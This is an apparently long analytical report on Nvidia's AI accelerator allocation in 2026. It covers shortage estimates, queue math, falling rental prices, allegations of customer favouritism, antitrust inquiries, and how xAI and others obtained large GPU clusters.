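Nvidia's stock of parts was also growing. Raw materials and unfinished goods made up 78% of its $31.6 billion inventory in July, up from 42% a year earlier, according to *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026). Hsiao attributes the change to early purchases of scarce memory for Vera Rubin. Only about $7 billion of the inventory was finished products, so Nvidia had little ready to sell to a buyer who wasn't already in the queue.

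Nvidia has bought $390 billion of supplies ahead, roughly enough for two years of revenue at the level it forecast in August. Kress expected a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, so costs would be about 27.5% of revenue. At that ratio, the supplies would support about $1.4 trillion of sales. This helps a newcomer in one respect, because suppliers have promised Nvidia the parts. Nvidia is also betting heavily on demand, and if demand falls short, it will need new customers far more than it did in 2026.

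### The size of the shortage in August 2026

In August Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, points out that this figure reflected how much Nvidia could supply, not how much customers wanted. Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling," which Martin and the analysts on the call took to mean that revenue could double.

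Martin gives $411 billion as analysts' average estimate of revenue in fiscal 2027, the base year. The gap then follows:

- Revenue with 70% growth: $411 billion × 1.7 = $699 billion
- Revenue if it doubled: $411 billion × 2 = $822 billion
- Unmet demand: $822 billion − $699 billion = $123 billion

The base now looks low. Nvidia earned $293.6 billion in the first three quarters, so a fourth quarter barely better than the third would bring it to $411 billion. Shilov reports that Nvidia also raised its fiscal 2028 forecast in November. A larger base would increase all three numbers without changing the argument.

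The demand figure is less reliable than the supply figure. It comes from customers' forecasts, and a customer that expects Nvidia to cut its allocation has good reason to ask for more than it needs. Several cloud companies may also be including the same AI developer's business in their forecasts. Nvidia, too, gains when investors and customers believe there is a shortage. The true gap in August was therefore probably smaller than $123 billion, although nobody outside Nvidia can say by how much.

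The number of accelerators will also grow more slowly than revenue, because prices are rising. Nvidia's price increases take effect at the start of fiscal 2028, and a Vera Rubin rack costs much more than a GB300 rack with the same number of GPUs. Nomura's forecasts imply only 25% more racks in 2027 than in 2026, compared with 70% growth in revenue.

At an assumed $60,000 each, slightly above Morgan Stanley's estimate for the Rubin GPU alone, 50,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion, or 0.4% of $699 billion. Buying them in complete racks would cost $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion, or 0.8% to 0.9%. In either case, Nvidia could fill the order from the coming year's output with little effect on its other customers.

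Whether it does so depends on how it divides the shortage. With $699 billion of supply and $822 billion of demand, Nvidia could give every customer 85% of what it asked for:

| Nvidia's rule | What the newcomer receives |
|---|---|
| Serve the newcomer first | 50,000 |
| Cut every order equally | 42,500 |
| Serve all existing customers first | 0 |

If Nvidia serves existing customers first, a 10% increase in supply would leave a newcomer with nothing. The additional output would be worth $70 billion, more than 20 times the newcomer's order, but existing customers would take the entire supply of $769 billion. The newcomer would receive nothing until supply exceeded $822 billion. With a better place in the queue, the newcomer would receive all 50,000 accelerators without any increase in supply, so priority matters more to a newcomer than total capacity.

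Real allocation doesn't follow these three rules exactly. But the newcomer's order is so small relative to total output that a shortage alone wouldn't explain a wait of years. If Nvidia did make the newcomer wait that long, it would be because it preferred to serve other customers.

### The queue rule and why it misleads a newcomer

A standard rule gives the average wait in a steady queue:

average wait = backlog ÷ output rate

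Suppose that Nvidia has a backlog of 50,000 racks and produces 75,000 per year, or 6,250 per month. The average wait is then eight months. If Nvidia serves customers in order of arrival, a newcomer waits eight months for its first rack, because Nvidia must first make the 50,000 racks already on order.

When some customers go first, the average can stay the same while the newcomer's wait becomes much longer, because every customer that moves forward pushes another one back. The newcomer has to wait for the existing backlog and also for priority orders that arrive after its own:

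newcomer's wait = backlog ahead of it ÷ (output rate − rate of new priority orders)

| New priority orders per month | Capacity left for the queue | Newcomer's wait for its first rack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 racks | 6,250 racks | 8 months |
| 3,125 racks | 3,125 racks | 16 months |
| 5,000 racks | 1,250 racks | 40 months |
| 6,250 racks or more | none | no end |

As priority orders take up more of the output, the wait for everyone else grows slowly at first and then very fast, so a modest change in how many customers have priority can matter more than a new factory. With 5,000 priority racks per month, a 10% increase in output would raise the capacity left for the queue from 1,250 racks per month to 1,875 and cut the wait from 40 months to about 27. If Nvidia instead moved the newcomer to the front of the queue, its order would take about three and a half days of production.

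The rule has two other weaknesses here. It assumes that orders arrive about as fast as Nvidia fills them, but in August they seemed to be arriving faster, so a buyer that joined later would wait longer than the calculated average. It also treats every order as firm. If a fifth of the backlog in the example disappeared, the wait under first-come, first-served would fall from eight months to just over six. By late November the second weakness looked more important.

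### Signs of surplus in November 2026

Rental prices were the clearest sign that the market had loosened. The Information found that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026). 财联社 attributes the fall partly to the new US export order, which left more chips in the United States, and partly to more expensive financing and delays in building data centers.

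Other prices fell less. The chief executive of Featherless AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, said he had leased B200 and B300 GPUs for three to five years at 20% below October's average. The hourly price of a B200 fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24, according to data from the rental marketplace Ornn. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. He has an interest in saying so because he rents out such clusters, but the claim would fit a market in which small lots are plentiful and large connected ones are not.

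Some AI developers had also rented too much capacity. Brokers said startups were trying to pass on what they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic was handing back chips. This returned capacity competes with what the neoclouds have just installed.

SemiAnalysis expects the loosening to continue. In a November 25 report, it warned that the export order could send more chips to US buyers just as Google and Amazon increase the supply of their own accelerators, according to 东方财富网's *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (2026). It also sharply cut its forecasts of GPU spending, according to 东方财富网's *重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调* (2026).

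The Wall Street Journal published a more damaging account in mid-November. *NVIDIA Allegedly Engineered Scarcity By Funding AI Startups To Buy Its GPUs* (Captn Jank, 2026), a forum repost of a TechPowerUp article, relays the main allegations. According to the Journal, Nvidia was due to receive an "avalanche" of GPUs from TSMC for which it had no immediate buyers, and it invested in young companies that would buy them, which kept up the appearance of a shortage. At a meeting in August, Kress reportedly urged Huang to scale back these arrangements. The Journal also reported that some of the small cloud companies could not afford the GPUs without help.

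If that is right, part of the August gap was demand that Nvidia had paid for itself. In August Kress told investors that the company had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI developers, and that demand supported by Nvidia's balance sheet would contribute about a quarter of its business in the following year. A quarter of $699 billion is about $175 billion, more than the estimated shortage. Subtracting the full amount would be wrong, because some of those developers would have bought Nvidia's chips with other investors' money anyway. But the amount is large enough to show that the shortage depended heavily on Nvidia's willingness to finance its customers.

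The large supply commitments fit this account, since a company that has agreed to buy parts at twice its current rate of use needs many customers. But they also fit Nvidia's explanation that it was preparing for Vera Rubin and securing memory before prices rose further, so the commitments alone can't show which explanation is better.

Memory demand has also weakened among Chinese cloud companies, which have reduced their orders for 2027, according to TrendForce research in TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*. TrendForce expects prices to fall for flash memory, which stores data in drives. Cheaper flash would reduce the cost of a data center but would not increase the supply of HBM for GPUs, so this is only weak evidence that Nvidia's tightest limit is easing.

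### Shortage and surplus at the same time

Nvidia's own results suggest the opposite. Its revenue for the quarter that ended in October, published on November 17, was $115.8 billion, compared with its forecast of $108 billion. Kress was then interim chief executive because Huang had left the company. Nvidia raised its forecast while she was in charge, although she had reportedly argued for more caution in August. It reinstated Huang on November 23.

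That forecast came two days before the new export licensing rules took effect and before most of the reports of falling rents. Nvidia had already excluded sales of data center chips to China from its August outlook. It would not have excluded sales to data centers elsewhere in Asia that planned to rent their chips to Chinese companies, and those sales are the most exposed to the new restrictions. Until Nvidia updates its guidance, the November forecast is good evidence of its order book on November 17 but weaker evidence of the market in December.

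Nomura's view is more useful because it separates the years. It cut its 2026 forecast because of parts shortages, not weaker demand, and raised its 2027 rack forecast from 66,000 to 75,000. It also warns of an "air pocket" in 2028, when it expects AI server shipments to grow only 3% as technical, regulatory and financing problems accumulate, according to 金融界. Growth of 54% in 2027 followed by 3% in 2028 would leave suppliers with much new capacity and few additional orders to fill it.

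The evidence best fits two markets, with supply easing faster in one than in the other. Blackwell GPUs that were already built or installed became easier to get in November, especially in small lots. New Vera Rubin racks remained scarce, since falling rents for older chips do not increase the supply of HBM4. A new cluster owner that wants 695 Vera Rubin racks should probably plan for a shortage through most of 2027.

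The first market can still affect the second through the neoclouds. When a neocloud earns less rent, it has less money for new racks and its lenders become more cautious. Rents may not have fallen enough to stop it from buying, though. A GB300 rack at just under $5 million costs about $69,000 per GPU, which eight to ten months of continuous rental would cover at SpaceX's reduced rate of $10 to $12 per hour. That excludes the building, electricity, staff and idle hours, and multi-year contracts probably bring in much less per hour. Still, a company with cheap financing and a finished site could make money at these prices, while one that borrowed heavily expecting October's rents may have to postpone its orders.

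If the largest buyers postponed a small share of their purchases, there would be enough racks for a newcomer. If SpaceX, xAI and the neoclouds bought 10% less in 2027 than Nomura expects, they would free 4,100 to 4,500 racks, about six times the example order. Nvidia could offer those racks to the newcomer, use them to bring forward Amazon's deliveries, or allocate them to a customer that has waited longer.

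## How Nvidia decides who is served first

Nvidia could end a shortage at once by raising its price until customers wanted no more accelerators than it could make. If it keeps the price lower, some customers willing to pay that price go without, and Nvidia needs another way to divide its supply, which economists call rationing. A seller can serve customers in order of arrival, cut every order by the same proportion, draw lots, or use its own judgment. Using its own judgment gives the seller the most power, because every customer then has a reason to please it.

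A place near the front of the line can be worth a lot of money. By the August 2026 estimates above, customers wanted $822 billion of products in the coming fiscal year and Nvidia could supply $699 billion, so demand exceeded supply by 17.6% at Nvidia's prices. The price rise that would have closed this gap depends on how readily buyers cut back:

price rise needed = (demand ÷ supply)^(1/e) − 1

Here e is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%.

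| Elasticity (e) | Price rise needed | On a $7.8 million rack | On 695 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | $1.4 million | $0.95 billion |
| 0.5 | 38% | $3.0 million | $2.1 billion |

A customer that gets its racks at Nvidia's price keeps this difference. The true amount is probably smaller, since customers had reason to pad their forecasts and the market loosened in November. But even a tenth of the lower figure would be $95 million on the example order.

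A seller that charges far less than its customers would pay can ask for something else in return, such as a promise not to buy rival chips, the names of the end users, or extra purchases of its networking equipment. It can also favor companies in which it owns shares. It gives up this power if it serves customers strictly in order of arrival.

### The rule Huang has described

In the April 2026 interview, Patel suggested that Nvidia divided scarce GPUs among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda because it wanted them to exist. Huang rejected the premise and said that Nvidia serves customers "first in, first out" once they have placed purchase orders. The one exception he allowed was that Nvidia may pass over a customer whose data center isn't ready or lacks some component, so that products keep moving out of Nvidia's own factory.

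Huang also said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. Other chip companies raise prices when demand is high, but he considers this bad business and wants customers to be able to rely on a quote. Nvidia's prices did rise in 2026, but its profit margins suggest that it was mostly passing on costs. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter that ended in July and 74.8% for the next. It forecast 71% to 72% for the quarter after that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If Nvidia were charging as much as a shortage allowed, its margin would more likely have risen.

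Nvidia described the rule as early as February 2024, when Huang said on an earnings call that the company did its best to "allocate fairly" and saw no point in allocating chips to a data center that wasn't ready. In September 2025, after announcing a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, Nvidia said that its investments would not affect supply to other customers and that every customer would remain a priority, whether or not Nvidia owned a stake in it.

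Even if Nvidia is sincere, the rule leaves it many decisions, including which orders to believe. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia told investors that customers can generally cancel, change or delay purchases with little notice and no penalty, because most sales rest on ordinary purchase orders. Contracts for the largest clusters may be stricter. But where canceling is free, buyers in a strict queue gain by ordering early and asking for more than they need. Nvidia therefore has a good reason to judge whether an order is real, and in doing so it can easily start to favor some customers over others.

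The meaning of "first in" is also unclear for an order that stretches over years. Amazon plans to deploy 2 million GPUs by July 2028. If Nvidia counts them as a single order from August 2026, all of them, even those Amazon doesn't want until 2028, come ahead of a newcomer's order placed in December. Nvidia could sort orders by requested delivery date instead, but it would then have to choose among customers that want the same month.

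Even when Nvidia fills a server maker's order in its turn, the server maker decides which of its own customers gets the machines. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August. Nvidia does not name them, but some may be server makers.

First-come, first-served allocation puts newcomers at a disadvantage even without favoritism, because hyperscalers can forecast and finance their purchases years ahead and so tend to order first.

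### The example order in a strict queue

Suppose Nvidia follows its rule exactly and the queue is the illustrative one from the previous section, with 50,000 racks on order and 6,250 made each month. The newcomer orders 695 racks in mid-December 2026.

1. Nvidia accepts the purchase order and places it behind the 50,000 racks. Every later order goes behind the newcomer's.
2. Eight months later, in mid-August 2027, Nvidia has made those 50,000 racks and the newcomer is at the front.
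3. Nvidia checks whether the newcomer's site is ready.
4. If it is, the newcomer receives the next 695 racks, which take about three and a half days to make.
5. The newcomer spends eight weeks connecting and testing them, and the cluster works in mid-October 2027.

The process takes 10 months, compared with 17 in the middle case. The first rack arrives two months later than in that case, but the rest follow almost immediately, because a strict queue finishes one order before starting the next. Nvidia and its manufacturers would probably mix several orders, and few newcomers could install 695 racks in a week. Still, a newcomer with a finished site whose racks arrive gradually over nine months is receiving a share of output, which is not the rule Huang described.

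The outcome for an unfinished site depends on whether its order keeps its place in line when Nvidia passes over it, which Huang did not explain in the interview.

| Site | What Nvidia does | Racks arrive | Cluster works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready in mid-August 2027 | Delivers in turn | mid-August 2027 | mid-October 2027 |
| Two months late | Holds the order's place | mid-October 2027 | mid-December 2027 |
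| Two months late | Moves the order to the back in August | mid-April 2028 | mid-June 2028 |
| No power until mid-2029 | Holds the order's place | mid-2029 | late summer 2029 |

A two-month construction delay therefore sets the newcomer back either two months or eight, and Nvidia can decide which in each case without breaking its stated rule. Nvidia also judges what counts as ready, which is rarely obvious in a building where only some halls have power and cooling. A buyer that will have no power until 2029 gains little by ordering in 2026 unless it knows that Nvidia will hold its place.

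### Signs that Nvidia uses its judgment

At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, Huang told a group of neocloud executives to make their customers pay upfront and complained that they charged too little, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Dina (2026) in *Nvidia's new boss is expected to rein in its AI financing*. He added that he did not need them: "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" The Journal got the quote from two executives who heard it and a third who learned of it from others.

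Huang may have been joking or bargaining. According to the same account, he had told his finance staff that big cloud providers planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia committed to more wafers and memory than it needed. Nvidia would then need the neoclouds as customers. There is no evidence that it moved any of their capacity to Musk. If Huang meant future output that nobody had ordered yet, he could offer it to Musk without putting him ahead of existing orders. But the executives had reason to take the remark seriously only if they believed that Huang could choose among customers, because a chief executive bound by order dates could not threaten to give Musk racks that neoclouds had already ordered.

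A month later, The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reported that Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia allocates chips among its many cloud customers, and that doing so will become more important as a possible glut approaches. He would have little reason to watch a queue that ran on order dates alone. He might only have been checking which sites were ready, though that also takes judgment.

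Nvidia has since begun requiring neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any GPUs, according to a report by The Information summarized in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can also take the chips back if the data center falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

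Nvidia could have innocent reasons to want such a list. It would help the company comply with the new US export rules and act on its earlier statement that it would not sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. It would also expose any double counting in the neoclouds' forecasts. Whatever the reason, Nvidia would know who would use the chips before deciding whether to supply them.

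Nvidia may have gone further with some cloud companies. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* relayed a claim that Nvidia had told cloud providers they could lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. Nvidia denied pausing the program, but that denial doesn't establish whether it had imposed the condition.

A new cluster owner uses its accelerators itself, so it would be its own only customer. A developer that leaves the cloud is no longer subject to the neocloud's decisions, but it becomes more visible to Nvidia.

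### Sales to hyperscalers and to everyone else

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into sales to hyperscalers and sales to "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise," which covers neoclouds, ordinary companies and government buyers. A new cluster owner would probably belong to the second group. The October 2025 figures in the table are approximate because they are calculated from growth rates listed by secwatch.observer.

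| Quarter ended | Hyperscalers | Everyone else | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% |
| October 2025 | about $35.1 billion | about $16.1 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The share of sales going to customers other than Nvidia's largest rose from about 31% to 44% in the year to October 2026, and sales to this group nearly tripled. Its share should have fallen if Nvidia had served its largest customers first throughout the shortage. This is encouraging for a newcomer. At $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion, the example order would have been only 11% to 13% of what the group bought in the last quarter of that period.

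The same numbers would fit a policy of favoring neoclouds, or no policy. Hyperscalers have accelerators of their own and may have wanted fewer of Nvidia's. The categories are also unstable. In mid-2026, Nvidia moved one company from the second group to the first because that company's business model had changed. Some hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, so part of what Nvidia sells to "everyone else" serves the largest companies. Most importantly, revenue measures what each group received, not what it asked for or how long it waited.

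### Customers that Nvidia finances

Huang told Patel that Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners, and that when it invests in one AI model company it invests in all of them. He also said that without Nvidia's help, CoreWeave would not exist and Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are. When Patel asked how he reconciled these statements, Huang answered that the companies had come to Nvidia with a business plan, expertise and enthusiasm, and that Nvidia would help such companies get started.

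Nvidia bought $17.5 billion of securities in private companies in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, up from $1.5 billion a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). By late July its equity investments came to $99 billion, and it had committed to another $25 billion. Its guarantees and other promises for new data centers could add up to $164.5 billion more, according to Parekh's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* in The Information. The Information compared Nvidia's role to that of a central bank.

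Two programs account for most of the commitments. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for 20 years. It has also promised to pay AI clouds $36 billion for computing capacity, typically over six years. This obligation shrinks as the clouds find other customers for the capacity.

Nvidia's financial backing can change who is served first even if Nvidia fills orders strictly in sequence. A company with that backing can borrow sooner, so it can place its purchase order sooner. If Nvidia also guarantees the lease on the company's building, the building is more likely to be ready when the company's turn comes. Nvidia could therefore largely determine the sequence by choosing whom to finance. The promise that an equity stake does not affect supply would then be true in a narrow sense, but it would do little to reassure a newcomer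 without such backing.

The Ohio agreement is also the clearest documented case of Nvidia getting exclusivity in return for support. According to Nvidia's August filing, the campus will host only Nvidia's computing equipment, with limited exceptions. The condition applies only to this site, and OpenAI can still use other chips elsewhere. The condition is tied to financing rather than supply, though a customer that needs both may see little difference.

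Nvidia has become more careful with this money. It had paused some deals by the end of August and reduced its commitment to the Ohio lease, according to the Journal account that Dina relays. Kress told investors in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support. Nvidia also lets some investment-grade customers pay over a longer period, but this is unlikely to help a young AI developer with a weak credit rating. For the example order, a newcomer should plan to bring at least $5 billion of its own.

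### Buyers that also use rival chips

The most serious accusation is that Nvidia delays shipments to customers that buy from its competitors. Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that many companies would deny having met Groq if Nvidia asked, because they feared that their Nvidia orders would take longer to arrive. Scott Herkelman, a former executive at AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, then wrote on social media that Nvidia often failed to ship what such customers had ordered and avoided putting anything in writing.

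Both men had worked for companies that competed with Nvidia, and neither named a customer whose order had arrived late. Ross was describing what buyers feared, and that fear could influence their choices even if Nvidia had never punished anyone. Later that year, Nvidia said in general terms that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. Huang told Patel that he was not offended when customers tried other chips, because otherwise they would not know how good Nvidia's were.

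Nvidia's treatment of its largest buyers supports Huang. Google and Amazon make competing accelerators, and both still receive Nvidia's newest products in huge quantities. Patel pointed out that Anthropic relies mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips and that OpenAI has deals with AMD, yet Nvidia had reportedly invested up to $10 billion in Anthropic and $30 billion in OpenAI. If Nvidia consistently punished disloyalty, it would serve these four companies last.

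Google and Amazon are the customers Nvidia would lose the most by offending. A newcomer that mentions a bid from AMD lacks this protection because its order is so small by Nvidia's standards. The experience of Google and Amazon is therefore good evidence that Nvidia does not punish everyone who uses rival chips, but weak evidence of how it would treat a first-time buyer.

### What competition authorities have examined

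Nvidia discloses that competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea have requested information about its "efforts to allocate supply," among many other subjects. In August 2026 it was still receiving such requests and expected more. An authority that obtained the order book with its dates could quickly check whether Nvidia follows Huang's rule, but none has published such a check.

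Fortune (2024) reported in August, citing The Information, that the US Justice Department was looking into claims that Nvidia had threatened to punish customers who also bought from rivals. The department's staff also asked whether customers got better supply and prices if they used only Nvidia's technology or bought its complete systems, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted by the legal services company Lawtrades. The question about complete systems matters for the example order, which consists entirely of complete Nvidia racks.

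In September 2024, Fortune (2024) carried a report that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Nvidia denied receiving one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* explains that the department can also issue a civil investigative demand, which compels answers while officials are still deciding whether to bring a case. The two accounts may therefore differ mainly over the name of the document. In more than two years, the department has announced neither a lawsuit nor an end to the inquiry, so a newcomer is unlikely to get help from it before its racks arrive.

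As far as Nvidia has disclosed, the European Union has likewise only requested information about allocation. France began earlier. In September 2023 its competition authority searched a graphics card company that press reports identified as Nvidia, and it has since collected information about competition in graphics cards and cloud computing. By August 2026 it was asking whether gaming GPUs and data center GPUs are separate product categories. This question usually comes early in a competition case, because officials must define a market before they can decide whether a company dominates it. The authority was not yet close to a finding about who gets served first.

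Chinese regulators have gone furthest. They approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox on conditions about how Nvidia would supply Chinese customers. On September 15, 2025, they published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by offering China weaker products. Nvidia says it offered the weaker products to comply with US export controls. The case remained open in August 2026 and could end in fines or restrictions on Nvidia's networking business in China. Because it concerns unequal treatment of a whole country under American law, it provides very little evidence of how Nvidia ranks two American customers who order the same rack.

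### How outsiders could tell a queue from favoritism

Someone without access to Nvidia's order book could compare pairs of customers. Take two companies that ordered the same product and had their sites ready. In a strict queue, the one that ordered first always receives its racks first. An overtake is a pair in which the later order arrives first:

overtaking rate = overtakes ÷ comparable pairs

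Ten customers give 45 pairs. The share of pairs in which the later order is delivered first would be zero in a strict queue and about 50% if order dates made no difference. Real deliveries would fall somewhere in between, because export reviews and missing parts delay some orders for innocent reasons. Who overtakes whom is therefore more informative than the number of overtakes. Suppose Nvidia had invested in five of the ten customers, and those five went ahead in nine of the ten overtakes between the two groups. If each overtake were an independent coin toss, a result at least that favorable to them would happen about 1% of the time. Overtakes aren't fully independent, since one badly delayed customer can account for several, so a careful researcher would want more than ten companies.

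Some of this information is public. CoreWeave and Nebius are listed companies that report their spending commitments and the capacity they bring into service. Satellite images and power companies' records can help show when a site was ready, without relying on what Nvidia or the customer says. Order dates are the hardest to find, although purchase orders sometimes become public, like those Data Gravity examined for the GB300. Measuring readiness separately is essential, since companies backed by Nvidia may well be served sooner simply because they finish their buildings sooner.

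Researchers could test the accusation about rival chips by checking whether customers that announce a large purchase from AMD or Google then see their Nvidia deliveries slip further behind schedule than everyone else's. The date of the announcement matters, since a customer may have turned to a rival because Nvidia was already late. *Jensen Huang Resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (Vincent, 2026) reported Huang's resignation in November 2026. His absence lasted less than two weeks, which is too short for delivery records to show how much allocation depends on him personally.

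A better test of whether Nvidia fills orders in sequence or favors some customers may come in early 2027. Nvidia has stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and if it sends those racks elsewhere, some customers will receive them ahead of schedule. In a true queue, all customers waiting for the same product, including newcomers, would move forward by about the same amount of time. If a few companies that Nvidia has financed receive their racks months early while others with finished sites keep their old dates, favoritism would be the more likely explanation.

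## How earlier newcomers obtained tens of thousands of accelerators

Order dates are mostly private, so the best evidence on how Nvidia treats newcomers comes from companies that started without a large cluster and got one. The best-documented case is Elon Musk's xAI, which rented accelerators at first and was running 100,000 of its own about 14 months after its founding. CoreWeave had Nvidia as an investor. Humain and G42, two state-backed companies in the Gulf, had money but needed the US government's permission.

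### xAI's first Colossus cluster

xAI began as a cloud customer and could not rent enough. In December 2023, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison told analysts that his company had supplied the GPUs for the first version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, but "boy did they want a lot more GPUs than we gave them," according to The Stack's *Larry Ellison*. Oracle was short of capacity too, and said it had missed out on hundreds of millions of dollars of revenue as a result.

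By July 2024 xAI had contracted for 24,000 H100s from Oracle, according to Musk, and the two companies had discussed another deal worth $10 billion. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI drops plans for $10bn Oracle cloud expansion* cites a report that the talks failed because Oracle could not meet Musk's timeline and doubted that xAI's preferred site had enough power. Musk said xAI would build the next cluster itself because it could catch up only by being faster than its competitors.

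xAI put the cluster, called Colossus, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It came online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 with 100,000 H100s, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*. NVIDIA (2024) announced that xAI and Nvidia had built the facility and the computer together in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. That is faster than the four weeks allowed for connection and testing in the short case above, although training may have begun on only part of the cluster.

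The 122 days xAI took in Memphis measure construction, not the wait for chips. The investment firm BOND dates the first job across all four data halls to August 30, so construction would have started on April 30. Hetzner reports that xAI selected the site only in June, but 122 days from then would have ended in October. xAI probably chose Memphis privately before it announced the project.

The order date for the H100s is not public. UBS estimated in early 2024 that the wait was three to four months, so an order placed on April 30 would have arrived between late July and late August. xAI could therefore have met its schedule without jumping ahead of other buyers. It also bought late in the H100's life, when production was mature, unlike a buyer of Vera Rubin in December 2026.

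The size of the order is harder to explain. Nvidia valued another batch of 12,000 H100s at more than $500 million, or about $42,000 each. At that price, 100,000 H100s would cost $4.2 billion, or 12% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2024. Even spread over two quarters, this was a large share for a company that had never bought on that scale. By comparison, the example order of 695 racks would be 5% to 6% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

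Nvidia may have made room for buyers like xAI by limiting its largest customers. Three unnamed companies each accounted for 12% of its revenue in that 2024 quarter, and Hetzner (2024), in *Three mystery whales have each spent $10 billion–plus on Nvidia’s AI chips*, took the equal shares as a sign that each was receiving a maximum allocation. But Nvidia rounds these percentages, so the true amounts could have differed by up to $350 million. Some of the three may have been server makers buying for many customers. xAI bought through two server makers, Dell and Supermicro, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Dell and Super Micro Computer to provide server racks for xAI supercomputer*.

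xAI then doubled the cluster. By its own account it reached 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, which BOND takes to mean the end of November 2024. The research group Epoch AI dates the equivalent of 200,000 H100s to February 17, 2025. On either date, the second 100,000 took three to six months.

### The chips first meant for Tesla

Musk got some of his early supply by giving one of his companies another's place in the queue. According to an Nvidia memo from December 2023, he was redirecting 12,000 H100s from Tesla to X, his social media company. In exchange, Tesla would get the 12,000 that X was due to receive in January and June. CNBC obtained the memo, and Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk told Nvidia to ship thousands of GPUs reserved for Tesla* quotes it.

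Musk confirmed the diversion in June 2024 and said that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, according to Bloomberg's *Musk gives explanation for why chips diverted from Tesla to X* (2024). An extension of Tesla's Texas factory, which was to house 50,000 H100s, was still unfinished. His explanation fits Nvidia's stated practice of passing over a customer whose site isn't ready, except that Musk, rather than Nvidia, chose who would take Tesla's place.

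X gained less time from the exchange than the headlines suggested. If half of X's own chips were due in January and half in June, it received 6,000 about one month early and 6,000 about six months early, an average of three and a half months. Tesla lost the same amount of time. The exchange didn't change how many chips Musk's companies received in total, so other customers were unaffected.

It is doubtful that the chips diverted from Tesla helped build Colossus. Hetzner wrote that they had given xAI a head start, but the memo names X, which had its own plans for a cluster. X was then seeking a tax break for AI equipment in an Atlanta data center it had leased for years. In *Elon Musk’s xAI is buying equipment—and getting a tax break*, Mathews (2025) could not establish whether the diverted chips went there. She dates Musk's request to the summer of 2023, months before the memo.

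The H100s that Musk moved from Tesla may have gone to X's Atlanta site. Local officials approved X's $700 million equipment plan in January 2024, within weeks of the memo, and the site has 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta*. That is close to Tesla's 12,000 H100s but not an exact match. Epoch AI tentatively dates the start of operations to February 2025. If these were Tesla's chips, and they had not been running somewhere else first, they sat idle for about a year, although Musk had moved them so that they would not go unused.

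Even if all 12,000 accelerators had gone to Memphis, xAI would still have needed another 88,000 from Nvidia, through its server makers, to complete the first cluster.

### The dinner with Huang

In September 2024, Ellison told analysts that he and Musk had taken Huang to dinner at Nobu in Palo Alto, an evening he described as "me and Elon begging Jensen for GPUs." He said they had pleaded with Huang to take more of their money and that "it worked," according to *Larry Ellison and Elon Musk ‘begged’ Nvidia’s Jensen Huang for more GPUs* (Gerut, 2024). Nvidia declined to comment.

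In April 2026, Huang told Patel that the dinner was wonderful but that nobody begged, and that the two men only had to place an order. He blamed press coverage of the dinner for starting the stories about how Nvidia allocates chips.

Ellison and Huang each had a reason to tell the story his way. Ellison was entertaining investors, who would be glad to hear that Oracle had access to scarce chips. Huang was defending a first-come, first-served rule that would look bad if a dinner could change the order. They agree that the dinner took place and that Nvidia supplied both companies. Neither gave the dates that would show whether the dinner got either company its chips sooner, which is what matters to other buyers.

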